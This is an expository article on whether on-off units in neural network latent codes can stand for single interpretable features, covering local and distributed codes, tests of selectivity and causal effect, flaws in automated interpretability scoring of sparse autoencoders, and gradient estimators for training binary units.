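# Can single on-off units in a neural network be trained to stand for single interpretable features?

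## Binary latent codes, local and distributed

Many neural networks have two halves. The first turns an input, such as a recording or a word, into a list of numbers called the latent code, and the second produces an output from that list. Each entry in the list is a unit. In a binary latent code, every unit is either on (1) or off (0).

Binary codes appeal to phoneticians, historical linguists and machine-learning researchers for much the same reason: an on-off unit looks like something a person could label. They hope each unit will stand for one feature, meaning a property of the data or the output that a person can name, such as the voicing that separates *z* from *s*. If that worked, people could read a model unit by unit, and could switch one unit to add or remove one property without changing anything else.

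Labelling each unit would take far less work than labelling each pattern. Eight units allow 256 patterns, and 128 units allow about 3.4 × 10^38. Nobody can examine that many patterns, but a person could realistically label 128 units, provided each label stays true whatever the other units are doing. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on how networks store features, gives this as the reason to care about the structure of codes. When the parts are independent, a person has to understand only the parts, not their exponentially many combinations.

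### A small model of speech sounds

Shain and Elsner (2019), in *Measuring the Perceptual Availability of Phonological Features During Language Acquisition*, asked how much of a language's sound system an infant could learn from the sound alone. They trained a network, small enough to describe almost completely, on recorded speech in English and in Xitsonga, a Bantu language of southern Africa. They cut the recordings into single speech sounds and withheld the labels from the network.

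Each sound enters the network as a series of 25-millisecond frames. Each frame holds 39 numbers that describe the balance of frequencies and how that balance is changing. The first half of the network, the encoder, takes up to 50 frames, or 1,950 numbers, and reduces them to eight probabilities, one for each unit. During training, the network sets each unit on or off at random according to its probability. After training, a unit is on if its probability exceeds 0.5. The second half, the decoder, turns the eight bits back into a stretch of sound. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between this reconstruction and the original, though the on-off step needs its own training rule. Both halves also receive a 16-number description of the speaker, so the eight bits don't need to encode who is speaking.

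Everything else that separates one sound from another has to pass through those eight bits. Shain and Elsner chose eight because it is the smallest number that can distinguish all the contrasting sounds of any known language. Linguists describe the Xitsonga sounds with 26 yes-no features. Those features overlap heavily, so eight bits can still identify the sounds, but there are too few units for each feature to have its own. Training also rewards good reconstruction rather than units that match features, and a deep decoder can use complicated logical combinations of bits. Shain and Elsner therefore counted a feature as present if any function of the eight bits could recover it, instead of looking for a single bit that represented, for example, voicing.

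### Local, sparse and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent items with a set of units is to give each item its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) gives the example of a computer keyboard, where each letter has its own key. The Scholarpedia article *Sparse coding* still calls a code local when several units respond to the same item, as long as each unit is highly selective. A local code is easy to read, but it needs at least one unit for every item.

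In a distributed code, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Hinton and colleagues also defined it more precisely: each unit stands for a set of items, and the overlap of the sets whose units are on identifies a particular item. Suppose one unit is on for words that begin with *c*, another for words of three letters, and another for words that end in *at*. Many words fit each description, but only *cat* fits all three.

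The researchers trained a small network of this kind to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings through 20 intermediate units. The network could have used a local code, with one intermediate unit per word, but after training each unit took part in many words. The network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised errors slightly for several words instead of erasing a single word, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to edit a network one unit at a time. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

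Codes also differ in how many units are on at once. Földiák puts local codes, with a single active unit, at one end of this scale and dense codes, with about half the units active on average, at the other. Sparse codes lie between them, with few units on for any one input but usually more than one. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) therefore treats a sparse code as a kind of distributed code.

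Sparseness affects how much a code can hold but doesn't determine what the units stand for, which Földiák considers much more important. One sparse code might assign each item a random handful of units. Another, equally sparse, might use each unit to mark a meaningful property, so that each item switches on the units for the properties it has. The random code can only be used to tell which item is present, while the meaningful code also shows which properties two items share and can describe new items.

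Ordinary computer text is a familiar example of an arbitrary code. In ASCII, the standard table for plain English characters, eight bits store a capital A as 01000001, B as 01000010 and C as 01000011. The code is exact, because no two characters share a pattern. The last bit marks only whether a character's position in the table is odd. It is on for A, C, E and every second letter after that, for the odd digits, and for the exclamation mark. Because all five vowels have odd positions, a person who had checked only vowels might label the bit "vowel", though it is also on for consonants such as K and S. The five rightmost bits together identify the letter, but none of them has a linguistic meaning by itself.

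ASCII does have one bit with an obvious use, the third from the left, which turns a capital letter into a small one when set to 1. For example, 01000001 is *A* and 01100001 is *a*. The designers of the table arranged this deliberately, but it holds only for letters. Switching the same bit in the digit 1 produces an invisible control code.

Olah works through similar choices for coloured shapes, with examples taken from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen objects. A local code uses sixteen units, one for each object, such as "red square". A code with a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape needs eight, with two on at a time. Numbering the objects in binary takes four. Of these codes, a person can read only the eight-unit one part by part. In the sixteen-unit code, a simple weighted sum of the units detects red objects perfectly although no unit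 stands for red, so detecting a feature this way doesn't show that any single unit stands for it.

It is hard to predict which sort of code training will produce. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, complained that psychologists and modellers were so sure the code would be distributed that few had checked. They trained small networks to sort 500-bit inputs into ten classes, and counted a unit as local if its activity for one class never overlapped with its activity for the rest. Usually between none and a tenth of the middle-layer units were local. Members of each class shared a block of bits, which gave the networks a shortcut, and the local units disappeared when the researchers randomly switched off about two fifths of that block. Single-class units can therefore appear without being specifically trained for,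 but in these networks they were a minority and depended on the shared bits being largely intact.

The philosopher Duede (2023) is more sceptical in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. In a fully distributed network, every unit contributes to everything, and adding one training example or just repeating the training changes all of those contributions. Duede concludes that, without evidence, there is no reason to expect any single unit to have a nameable content. This argument puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a unit does, but it does not exclude the occasional local unit that Gale and colleagues counted.

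Work on larger networks gives the sceptics considerable support. Individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) summarises one explanation, that networks store features as directions across many neurons. Speech models are a clear example. To find voicing, *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) takes the average internal state over all voiced sounds and subtracts the average over all other sounds. The difference is a direction through the whole representation, so no single entry has to represent voicing.

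### Why on-off units looked promising

These models use continuous units, which can take any value in a range and so can hold a lot of information in their exact values. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that a single unit with unlimited precision could carry infinite information. For instance, a decoder might use the first two digits of 0.7315 for the height of a vowel and the next two for some quirk of the recording. Someone who saw the value drift to 0.7328 could not tell that anything important had changed. An on-off unit has no spare digits because it carries at most one bit.

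For comparison, Shain and Elsner replaced their eight on-off units with eight continuous ones. The continuous version reconstructed the sounds more accurately, but its codes matched the linguists' sound categories less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.230 for Xitsonga, against 0.339 for the on-off version, and 0.192 for English, against 0.216. They attribute this to continuous units having more room to memorise the peculiarities of particular inputs.

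This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Scoring the continuous codes required rounding every value to 0 or 1, which discarded information that the decoder was using. For English, the advantage disappeared without the speaker description (0.193 for on-off units, 0.198 for continuous ones). The scores are also for whole eight-bit patterns, so they don't show whether any single bit matches a feature.

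Another drawback of continuous units is that they have no natural "off" state. For *In search of isoglosses*, Cathcart and Wandl (2020) trained networks to predict words in 13 Slavic languages from their Proto-Slavic ancestors, with a code of 128 values for each language. They observe that researchers struggle to connect such codes to individual features, partly because continuous values have no active and inactive states whose effects one could compare.

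Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, found the same problem in word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They took the entries with the largest values for *mathematics* and listed the other words that scored highly on each. For one entry, those words were "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses". It is hard to say what a high or low value on that entry means.

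Their case for sparsity starts from the observation that people describe an object by naming a few properties it has and leaving out the many it lacks. A description of Pittsburgh might mention its bridges and erratic weather, but probably wouldn't mention the absence of the Statue of Liberty. Bengio and colleagues make a related assumption about the world itself, that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation. If so, a code with few units on at a time at least has a suitable form for listing the relevant properties.

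Earlier results implied that an optimal code recovers the underlying variables only up to an arbitrary linear mixture, so a typical unit would blend several of them. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that if the variables are sparse and the activations cannot be negative, the optimal code aligns single units with single variables. The proof does not establish how far real data meet those conditions.

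On-off codes can also represent real data. Engineers have reconstructed speech from phonological features, and *Speech vocoding for laboratory phonology* (2016) reports that replacing graded feature values with yes-no values reduced perceived quality only minimally. But the engineers had chosen those features beforehand. The losses are less clear when a network has to find its own code, and *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) is still proposing ways to measure how faithfully such codes preserve their input.

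Subramanian and colleagues also wanted readable units, but objected that a binary entry cannot express how strongly a word has a property. They let values vary between 0 and 1, and added a training penalty that pushes them towards 0 or 1.

### Two codes for the same objects

Whether a code keeps all the information is a different question from whether its units have separate meanings, as a small example shows. Each object in the example has two yes-no features: colour *c*, which is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and shape *s*, which is 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. The features are independent, so an object's colour gives no clue to its shape.

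Code A stores (*c*, *s*), and Code B stores (*c*, *c* XOR *s*). XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Object | *c* | *s* | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 00 | 00 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 01 | 01 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

The XOR pattern also turns up in ordinary material. Hinton and colleagues found it in spelling, where *wig* and *leg* are English words but *weg* and *lig* are not. Whether one of these strings is a word depends on the pairing of first letter and vowel, and neither letter alone gives any hint.

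Both codes use two bits and give each of the four objects its own pattern. They differ only in that the red circle and the red square have swapped patterns. In code B, a second XOR recovers the shape: *c* XOR (*c* XOR *s*) = *s*. For example, the red circle is stored as 11, and 1 XOR 1 = 0, which is a circle. A decoder that can compute XOR will therefore rebuild every object perfectly from either code. The unit on the right stands for squares in code A, but for red circles and blue squares in code B.

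## What it means for one unit to track one feature

Saying that a unit "stands for" shape could mean that the unit is on for squares and off for everything else, or only that the shape can be determined from the code as a whole. It could also mean that switching the unit turns circles into squares, perhaps without ever changing anything else. People often confuse these claims, but a unit can satisfy some and not others. Code B is small enough to check these claims by hand.

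### Four claims and their measures

Selectivity is the claim that the unit is on exactly when the feature is present. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define an interpretable unit in roughly this way, as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Precision is the share of inputs with the unit on that have the feature. Recall is the share of inputs with the feature that have the unit on. A unit that is on for half of all squares and for nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The F1 score combines the two:

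F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

An input is a true positive if the feature is present and the unit is on, a false positive if only the unit is on, and a false negative if only the feature is present. Accuracy would be misleading because most features are rare. If a feature occurs in one input in a thousand, a unit that never comes on matches it on 99.9% of inputs but has an F1 of 0.

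A unit can be shown to be selective only over the inputs tested. Gale and colleagues cite a human brain cell that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters had shown about 100 images, and other researchers later estimated that another 50 to 150 images would also have activated the cell. Gale and colleagues also found "selectively off" units, which are off for one class and on for the rest. These units are just as informative, so it makes sense to compute F1 for the absence of a feature too.

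A feature is decodable if the whole code can be used to predict it. To measure decodability, a researcher trains a classifier to predict the feature from all the units and reports its accuracy on new inputs. Shain and Elsner used this standard for their eight-bit speech codes.

The third claim is causal: flipping the unit changes the feature in the output. Let *z* be a code and let *f* be something measured on the output, such as 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. The effect of unit *i* is then

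*f*(*z* with unit *i* on) − *f*(*z* with unit *i* off)

with every other unit held fixed. These other units are the context, and averaging over many contexts gives the mean effect.

The strictest claim is exclusivity, which means that flipping the unit changes the intended feature and nothing else, in any context. The effect on that feature should have the same size and direction in every context, so its standard deviation across contexts should be close to zero. For every other property, both the mean effect and the standard deviation should be close to zero. Researchers can check only the properties they think to measure.

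### The two codes put to the test

Suppose the four coloured shapes are equally common. For the flip tests, the table gives the mean effect with the spread in brackets.

| Unit | F1 for red | F1 for square | Effect on redness | Effect on squareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A, unit 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Code A, unit 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Code B, unit 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (0) | 0 (1) |
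| Code B, unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) |

Code A passes every test. In code B, unit 1 matches red perfectly, and switching it on always turns a blue object red, but doing so also changes the shape every time. When unit 2 is off, switching unit 1 on turns a blue circle (00) into a red square (10). When unit 2 is on, it turns a blue square (01) into a red circle (11). These shape changes are opposite and average to 0, so anyone who reported only the mean would wrongly conclude that unit 1 doesn't affect shape.

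Unit 2 of code B has no correlation with either feature, and its F1 of 0.5 is what an unrelated unit would get if it were on half the time. Yet flipping it always changes the shape and never the colour. "On" has no fixed meaning for this unit, because it gives a square among blue objects and a circle among red ones. The unit's effect depends on the state of another unit, which is called an interaction. A person could use unit 2 to switch the shape but couldn't label it "square".

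The results also depend on which objects are common. Suppose nine objects in ten are blue, with circles and squares still equally common in each colour. Unit 2 now has an F1 of 0.9 for squares, and switching it on has a mean effect of +0.8 on squareness. It classifies every blue object correctly and every red one incorrectly, but a test on unbalanced data like this can easily make it look like a slightly noisy shape unit.

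### Reading a feature from a few units

Shape is fully decodable from code B, but only by a classifier that can compute XOR. A classifier given only one unit gets 50% of the shapes right, which is no better than guessing. One that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of both units gets at most 75% right. Calling a feature "decodable" therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the kind of classifier used.

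A probe is a classifier that predicts a feature from a network's internal values, and a sparse probe is allowed to use only a few units, sometimes just one. A probe limited to one unit comes close to testing selectivity, while one that can use every unit tests decodability. Researchers often apply sparse probing to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a wide code with few active units, and to transcoders, which have the same design but predict a component's output from its input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes sparse probes as a measure of how well the encoder picks out information relevant to tasks such as detecting sentiment or language. Because the probe chooses from thousands of units, some will match the feature by chance, so researchers need to measure its accuracy on new data.

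A good probing score doesn't show that the sparse code is the best representation to probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared probes on sparse codes with ordinary probes, including cases with few examples or unreliable labels, and found no advantage for the sparse codes. Peng and colleagues, who review this work, count 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They point out that a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it came from. That is a fair objection to using sparse codes as detectors, but it doesn't settle whether a given unit tracks a given feature.

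### Language models as judges

The tests so far start from a feature that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of units, with no list of features to compare them to. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore used language models both to name the features and to check the names. They ran 10 million tokens of text (words or pieces of words) through a network and recorded where each unit came on. For each unit, an explainer model read 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and wrote a brief explanation of what they had in common. A scorer model then used the explanation to make predictions about other passages.

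In detection, the scorer decides whether the unit comes on anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether those are the tokens where the unit comes on. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test. Scores on the two tests can differ sharply. One unit's explanation, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the marked verbs, but the explanation was too vague about the kind of passage in which the unit comes on.

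A low score may therefore come from a poor explanation rather than from the unit. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) remove the explanation. They show a person or a model four passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. People chose correctly 64% of the time on average over 105 units, compared with 20% for guessing. A strong language model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83. The method still tests only when the unit comes on, not what happens when someone flips it.

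### Easy negatives and busy units

The scorer also needs passages in which the unit is off, and researchers usually pick these at random, as *DECODE* (2026) still does. Paulo and colleagues warn that this makes the test too easy. Most units are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage rarely contains anything like what the unit responds to.

Suppose a unit comes on for only half the occurrences of the word *search*, the word appears in one passage in a thousand, and the unit's explanation is "the word *search*". A test with 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones has about one chance in forty of including an inactive passage that contains the word. If it includes none, the explanation gets a perfect score. If all 50 inactive passages contained the word, the scorer would predict that the unit was on for every passage, and its accuracy would drop to 50%.

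Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, found a real unit much like this. It had perfect detection and fuzzing scores for words related to searching, but close reading showed that it stayed off for several such words in the same passages where it fired. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder negative examples from passages that activate similar units.

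Another check is to write new text that fits the explanation and see whether the unit responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a unit whose existing explanation was "third-person singular verbs". Sentences written to fit that description did not activate it. The unit fires on the word "Hates" in film titles.

A plain average of the scores over units can also hide a bad unit that is often on. For example, one code might have 99 good units, each scoring 0.9 and on for 0.5% of inputs, and one bad unit that scores 0.3 and is on for half of all inputs. A second code might have 100 units that each score 0.8 and are on for 1% of inputs. The first code has the higher plain average, 0.89 to 0.80, but about half of its activations come from the bad unit. Weighting each score by the unit's firing rate, the share of inputs for which it is on, lowers the first code's average to 0.60 and leaves the second's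 at 0.80.

On a small language model, Quirke and colleagues found that on-off units matched or beat graded ones in the plain average of fuzzing scores but often fell behind in the weighted average. In one run on a larger model, the on-off units did not fall behind after weighting. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, likewise reports that almost none of its frequently active units were clearly interpretable.

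The details of the test can themselves produce a high score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 units of the language model GPT-2. By Chen's reconstruction, the inactive passages had an average of 3.6 marks and the active ones 1.9. A rule that counted marks without using the explanation reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanation. The rule needed to know how many marks the inactive passages had, but a version without that information still reached about 0.90. Chen did not show that the shortcut changes which units rank highest, so comparisons between units may still be valid even though the absolute scores mean little.

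The rankings also have problems. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text, the random draw of example passages, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did. Fuzzing was the least reliable measure, and even paraphrasing the explanation could change a unit's score. Detection was steadier, but its top ten units on one random draw overlapped with its top ten on another about as much as expected by chance.

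### Codes the decoder has never seen

Flip tests avoid the judges' shortcuts but can give the decoder a code it never saw in training. Suppose the training data for code A contain no red circles, so the decoder has seen 00, 01 and 11 but never 10. Turning off the shape unit of a red square produces 10. One decoder might draw a red circle. Another, equally accurate on the training data, might draw a blue circle, so flipping the shape unit would also change the colour. Both decoders have the same codes and training data, so selectivity and decodability are the same for both. Only the flip test results differ, because the decoders respond differently to a code they were never trained on.

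With 128 units, nearly every possible code is missing from the training data. One safeguard is to look for pairs of codes that both occur in the data and differ in just one unit. There may be plenty of these pairs with eight units, but hardly any with many more units.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point. To any function from activations to outputs, they add a term that is zero for every observed activation but grows in a direction along which the observations never varied. No statistic computed from the observations can distinguish the new function from the old one, yet an edit in that direction can now have an effect of any size and either sign. They also looked at steering, which adds a multiple of a unit's output direction to a model's activations. Typically, almost the whole edit lay outside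 the variation among the prompts. But they had at most eleven prompts in each group, so that variation was bound to be narrow.

### Patterns in random units

A person who flips a unit and studies the outputs will probably find some difference to describe. With enough outputs and enough words to describe them, almost any flip can look like a change in politeness or vowel quality. Experimenters can control for this by mixing in flips of random units, or random edits of the same size, without telling the person which are which.

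Automated judges also need controls, and the result depends on what the researcher randomises. Paulo and colleagues had their judges score an untrained sparse autoencoder attached to an ordinary language model. Its median fuzzing score was 0.55, close to chance, against 0.76 for a trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* instead trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, these scored about as well as autoencoders trained on trained models. One likely reason is that the input is still real text, so a unit can score well by picking out a particular word, even if the model has learned nothing about it.

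For flips, the control edits also need to be as strong as the flips themselves. Paulo and colleagues note that a strong enough intervention is trivial to describe, because it can force the model to produce the same words whatever the prompt. They therefore compared interventions that changed the model's predictions by the same amount, and found that the effects of trained units were easier to explain than those of random units.

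### Whether interpretability scores predict effects

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a high score for a unit's explanation doesn't guarantee that intervening on the unit will have a clean effect. Such a guarantee would be useful because explanations are easy to score, while interventions are harder to interpret.

Quirke and colleagues sorted the on-off units in one layer of a small language model by fuzzing score and divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations. They switched off each group in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The damage was similar for all but two groups, both with very high scores. Fuzzing score may therefore be related to a unit's effect on prediction at the top of the scale, but the experiment found no relation over most of the range.

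Damage is an imperfect measure of causal importance, though. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which most of the variation in activations lies along a single direction. Several units often reconstruct that direction together, and each adds an unwanted part in other directions that the others cancel. For instance, two units might contribute (1, 5) and (1, −5), which add up to (2, 0). Removing the second leaves (1, 5), and most of the resulting error is in the second coordinate, where the pair had summed to zero. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 units with the largest effects had no counterpart when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. The problem did not appear in two Gemma models, where the dominant direction was weaker.

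Steering is a more direct test, because the researcher can check whether the intended concept appears in the output. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. They compared each autoencoder's interpretability score with a rating of how well its steered text expressed the concept, stayed relevant to the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better roughly 65% of the time. When they kept only the units with the strongest influence on the next token, the correlation fell to about zero. These figures compare whole autoencoders, so they are a weak guide to choosing a single unit.

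Paulo and colleagues compared individual units by measuring how well an explanation matched the text a model produced under intervention. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One unit made the model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple description. Judging that unit only by when it activates would miss its effect on the output, which is the easiest part of its behavior to interpret.

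Looking inside the model can do better than either kind of score. Guo and colleagues used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, to predict the effect of removing a single unit. Among removals that had any effect, the gradients gave the correct direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with only 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe read only the last position in each prompt, so it predicted no change for a unit that fired only earlier, which may explain why it did worse than chance.

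Exclusivity is harder still. One test in *SAEBench*, Neuronpedia's collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, checks whether independent concepts have their own units with separate causal effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites cases where the effect of steering varied with the prompt and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended, much like unit 2 of code B. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering has also improved a model's safety while damaging unrelated abilities. It found no earlier method for predicting, without intervening, which units would steer reliably and with few side effects.

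## How on-off units are trained

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and its gradient is its slope with respect to each weight. Training repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. On-off units disrupt this procedure because the step function that turns a unit on has no useful slope.

### Why the step gives no signal

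Each unit first computes an ordinary number, the pre-activation *a*, as a weighted sum of its inputs. Its output *b* is 1 if *a* is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose *a* = −0.2, so the unit is off, and suppose the loss is (*b* − 1)². The loss is then 1 with the unit off and 0 with it on. The slope with respect to *a* is a product of two slopes:

slope of loss in *b* × slope of *b* in *a* = −2 × 0 = 0

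The second slope is zero because a slightly larger *a* still leaves the unit off. Training therefore never changes *a*, even though turning the unit on would remove the whole loss. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) recall in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* that this problem led researchers to replace hard thresholds with smooth curves.

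One way to keep the threshold is to make the unit random. It comes on with probability *p* = σ(*a*), where σ(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At *a* = −0.2, *p* is 0.45. Each draw is still all or nothing, but the average loss over many draws changes smoothly with *a*. Its gradient is

σ′(*a*) × (loss with the unit on − loss with the unit off)

where σ′(*a*) = *p*(1 − *p*) is the slope of the sigmoid, and the difference in brackets is an average over the states of the other units. That difference is a flip test, with the loss as the measured output.

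Computing the average exactly means running the decoder on all 2^*n* codes for every training example. With eight units that is 256 runs, which is slow but possible, and *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) recommends the exact sum whenever it is feasible. With 128 units it is infeasible, so practical methods estimate the gradient from one or a few random codes. An estimate has bias if it is wrong on average, and high variance if it changes a lot from draw to draw.

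### Score-function estimation

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, uses only the code drawn and the loss that followed. For one on-off unit, the estimate is

(*b* − *p*) × loss

Bengio and colleagues prove that this gradient estimate is unbiased. In the example, the unit is off in 55% of draws, where the estimate is −0.45 × 1 = −0.45, and on in the other 45%, where the estimate is 0. The average is 0.55 × (−0.45) = −0.2475, which equals the true gradient.

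The problem is that the estimate has high variance. Suppose the loss also contains a constant 10 from errors that this unit cannot affect. The average estimate is still −0.2475, but a single draw now gives either −4.95 or +5.50, so it takes many draws to detect the small negative average.

Subtracting a baseline from the loss reduces the noise, and it adds no bias as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the unit's own draw. With a baseline of 10.45, both draws give −0.2475, so the noise disappears. No constant works this well for a large code, because the loss also changes with the draws of all the other units. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance grows in proportion to the size of the code. A popular remedy is to draw several codes for the same input and use the average loss of the others as the baseline for each. *Probabilistic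 Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) describes this leave-one-out method and ways to improve its baseline, and includes an image model with 200 binary units trained with two draws per gradient.

### The straight-through estimator

Geoffrey Hinton suggested a much cruder method, the identity version of the straight-through estimator, in a 2012 lecture. The network uses the real step to compute its output, but the gradient calculation treats the step's slope as 1.

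In the example, the estimated gradient is −2 × 1 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.2, *a* rises by 0.4 to 0.2, and the unit is on after one update. Another version substitutes the slope of the sigmoid, which never exceeds 0.25, and needs three updates:

| Update | *a* before | Sigmoid slope | Change in *a* | *a* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.200 | 0.2475 | +0.099 | −0.101 |
| 2 | −0.101 | 0.2494 | +0.100 | −0.001 |
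| 3 | −0.001 | 0.2500 | +0.100 | 0.099 |

Both versions moved the unit in the right direction, but the gradient estimate is usually the wrong size. For the random unit with the same *a*, the loss is 0 when on and 1 when off, so the true gradient is −1.00 times the sigmoid's slope. Straight-through instead uses the slope of the loss at whichever value was drawn, which is −2 when the unit is off (55% of the time) and 0 when it is on. The average is about −1.10 times the sigmoid's slope, 10% too steep. The error grows as *p* moves away from 0.5. The average is −1.90 times the sigmoid's slope for a unit that is on in 5% of draws, and −0.10 times for one that is on in 95%. The error arises because straight-through treats the loss as a straight line between off and on, but this loss is a curve.

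A curved loss can even give the straight-through estimate the wrong sign. *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) uses the toy loss (*b* − 0.45)² to show the dangers of biased estimates. The loss is 0.2025 when the unit is off (*b* = 0) and 0.3025 when it is on (*b* = 1), so the unit should always be off. But if *p* is the probability that the unit is on, the average straight-through slope is 2(*p* − 0.45) times the sigmoid's slope. Training therefore raises *p* when it is below 0.45 and lowers it when it is above, so the unit ends up coming on at random 45% of the time. This loss is a counterexample to Bengio and colleagues' statement that the estimate has the right sign in a network with one layer of such units.

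Despite this, straight-through often works well. Bengio and colleagues trained a digit classifier in which 2,000 on-off units switched parts of the network on and off. Each unit was on about a tenth of the time. Straight-through reached a test error of 1.39%, against 1.89% for the unbiased score-function estimator, which also needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the on-off part. The identity version of straight-through did better than the sigmoid version. The experiment was small, but it shows that a biased estimate can train a network better than an unbiased one if the unbiased one is noisy enough.

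Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016), in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the bias with slope annealing. They replaced the step, in the gradient calculation only, with a ramp:

max(0, min(1, (*ka* + 1) / 2))

The ramp runs from *a* = −1/*k* to *a* = 1/*k* and is flat elsewhere. During training, *k* increases, which brings the ramp closer to the true step but also widens the flat region. A unit at *a* = −0.3 gets a slope of 0.5 when *k* is 1 and a slope of 0 when *k* is 5. On a text-prediction task, raising *k* gradually from 1 towards 5 improved the result only from 1.25 to 1.24 bits per character. The researchers did not use the technique on larger text collections because a good schedule was hard to find.

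### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Straight-through keeps the step and substitutes its slope. A relaxation softens the step itself during training, so that the slope is genuine. Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues arrived independently at the same method in 2016, the former calling it Gumbel-softmax and the latter Concrete. For an on-off unit, it draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes

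*x* = σ((*a* + log *u* − log(1 − *u*)) / λ)

All the randomness is in *u*, so *x* is a smooth function of *a* and ordinary gradient descent works. *x* lies between 0 and 1 and exceeds 0.5 with probability exactly σ(*a*), so rounding it recovers the original random unit.

The temperature λ controls how soft the unit is. With *a* = −0.2 and *u* = 0.6, *x* is 0.55 at λ = 1, 0.89 at λ = 0.1 and practically 1 at λ = 0.01. A low temperature makes the training model more like the on-off one but makes the gradients erratic. At λ = 0.01, the slope of *x* is close to zero for most draws and can reach 25 for the rare draws that land near the threshold. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training, but not to zero.

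If the temperature is too high, a soft unit could settle on an exact value such as 0.37. It would then be a continuous unit again, able to carry extra information in its digits. Maddison and colleagues show that for on-off units, a temperature of 1 or less keeps the values from bunching in the middle. They warn that ordinary bell-curve noise does not guarantee this.

Jang and colleagues compared these methods on images of handwritten digits, using layers of 200 on-off units. One task was to predict the bottom half of a digit from the top half, and the other was to encode and reconstruct whole digits. Lower losses are better:

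| Training rule | Predicting half a digit | Encoding whole digits |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 72.0 | 112.2 |
| Straight-through | 58.9 | 116.0 |
| Straight-through with slope annealing | 58.7 | 111.5 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 58.5 | 105.0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, with real on-off values in the forward pass | 59.3 | 111.5 |

Gumbel-softmax performed best on both tasks, but only narrowly on the first. Straight-through did much better than the score function on one task and worse on the other, so the estimators are hard to rank without naming a task.

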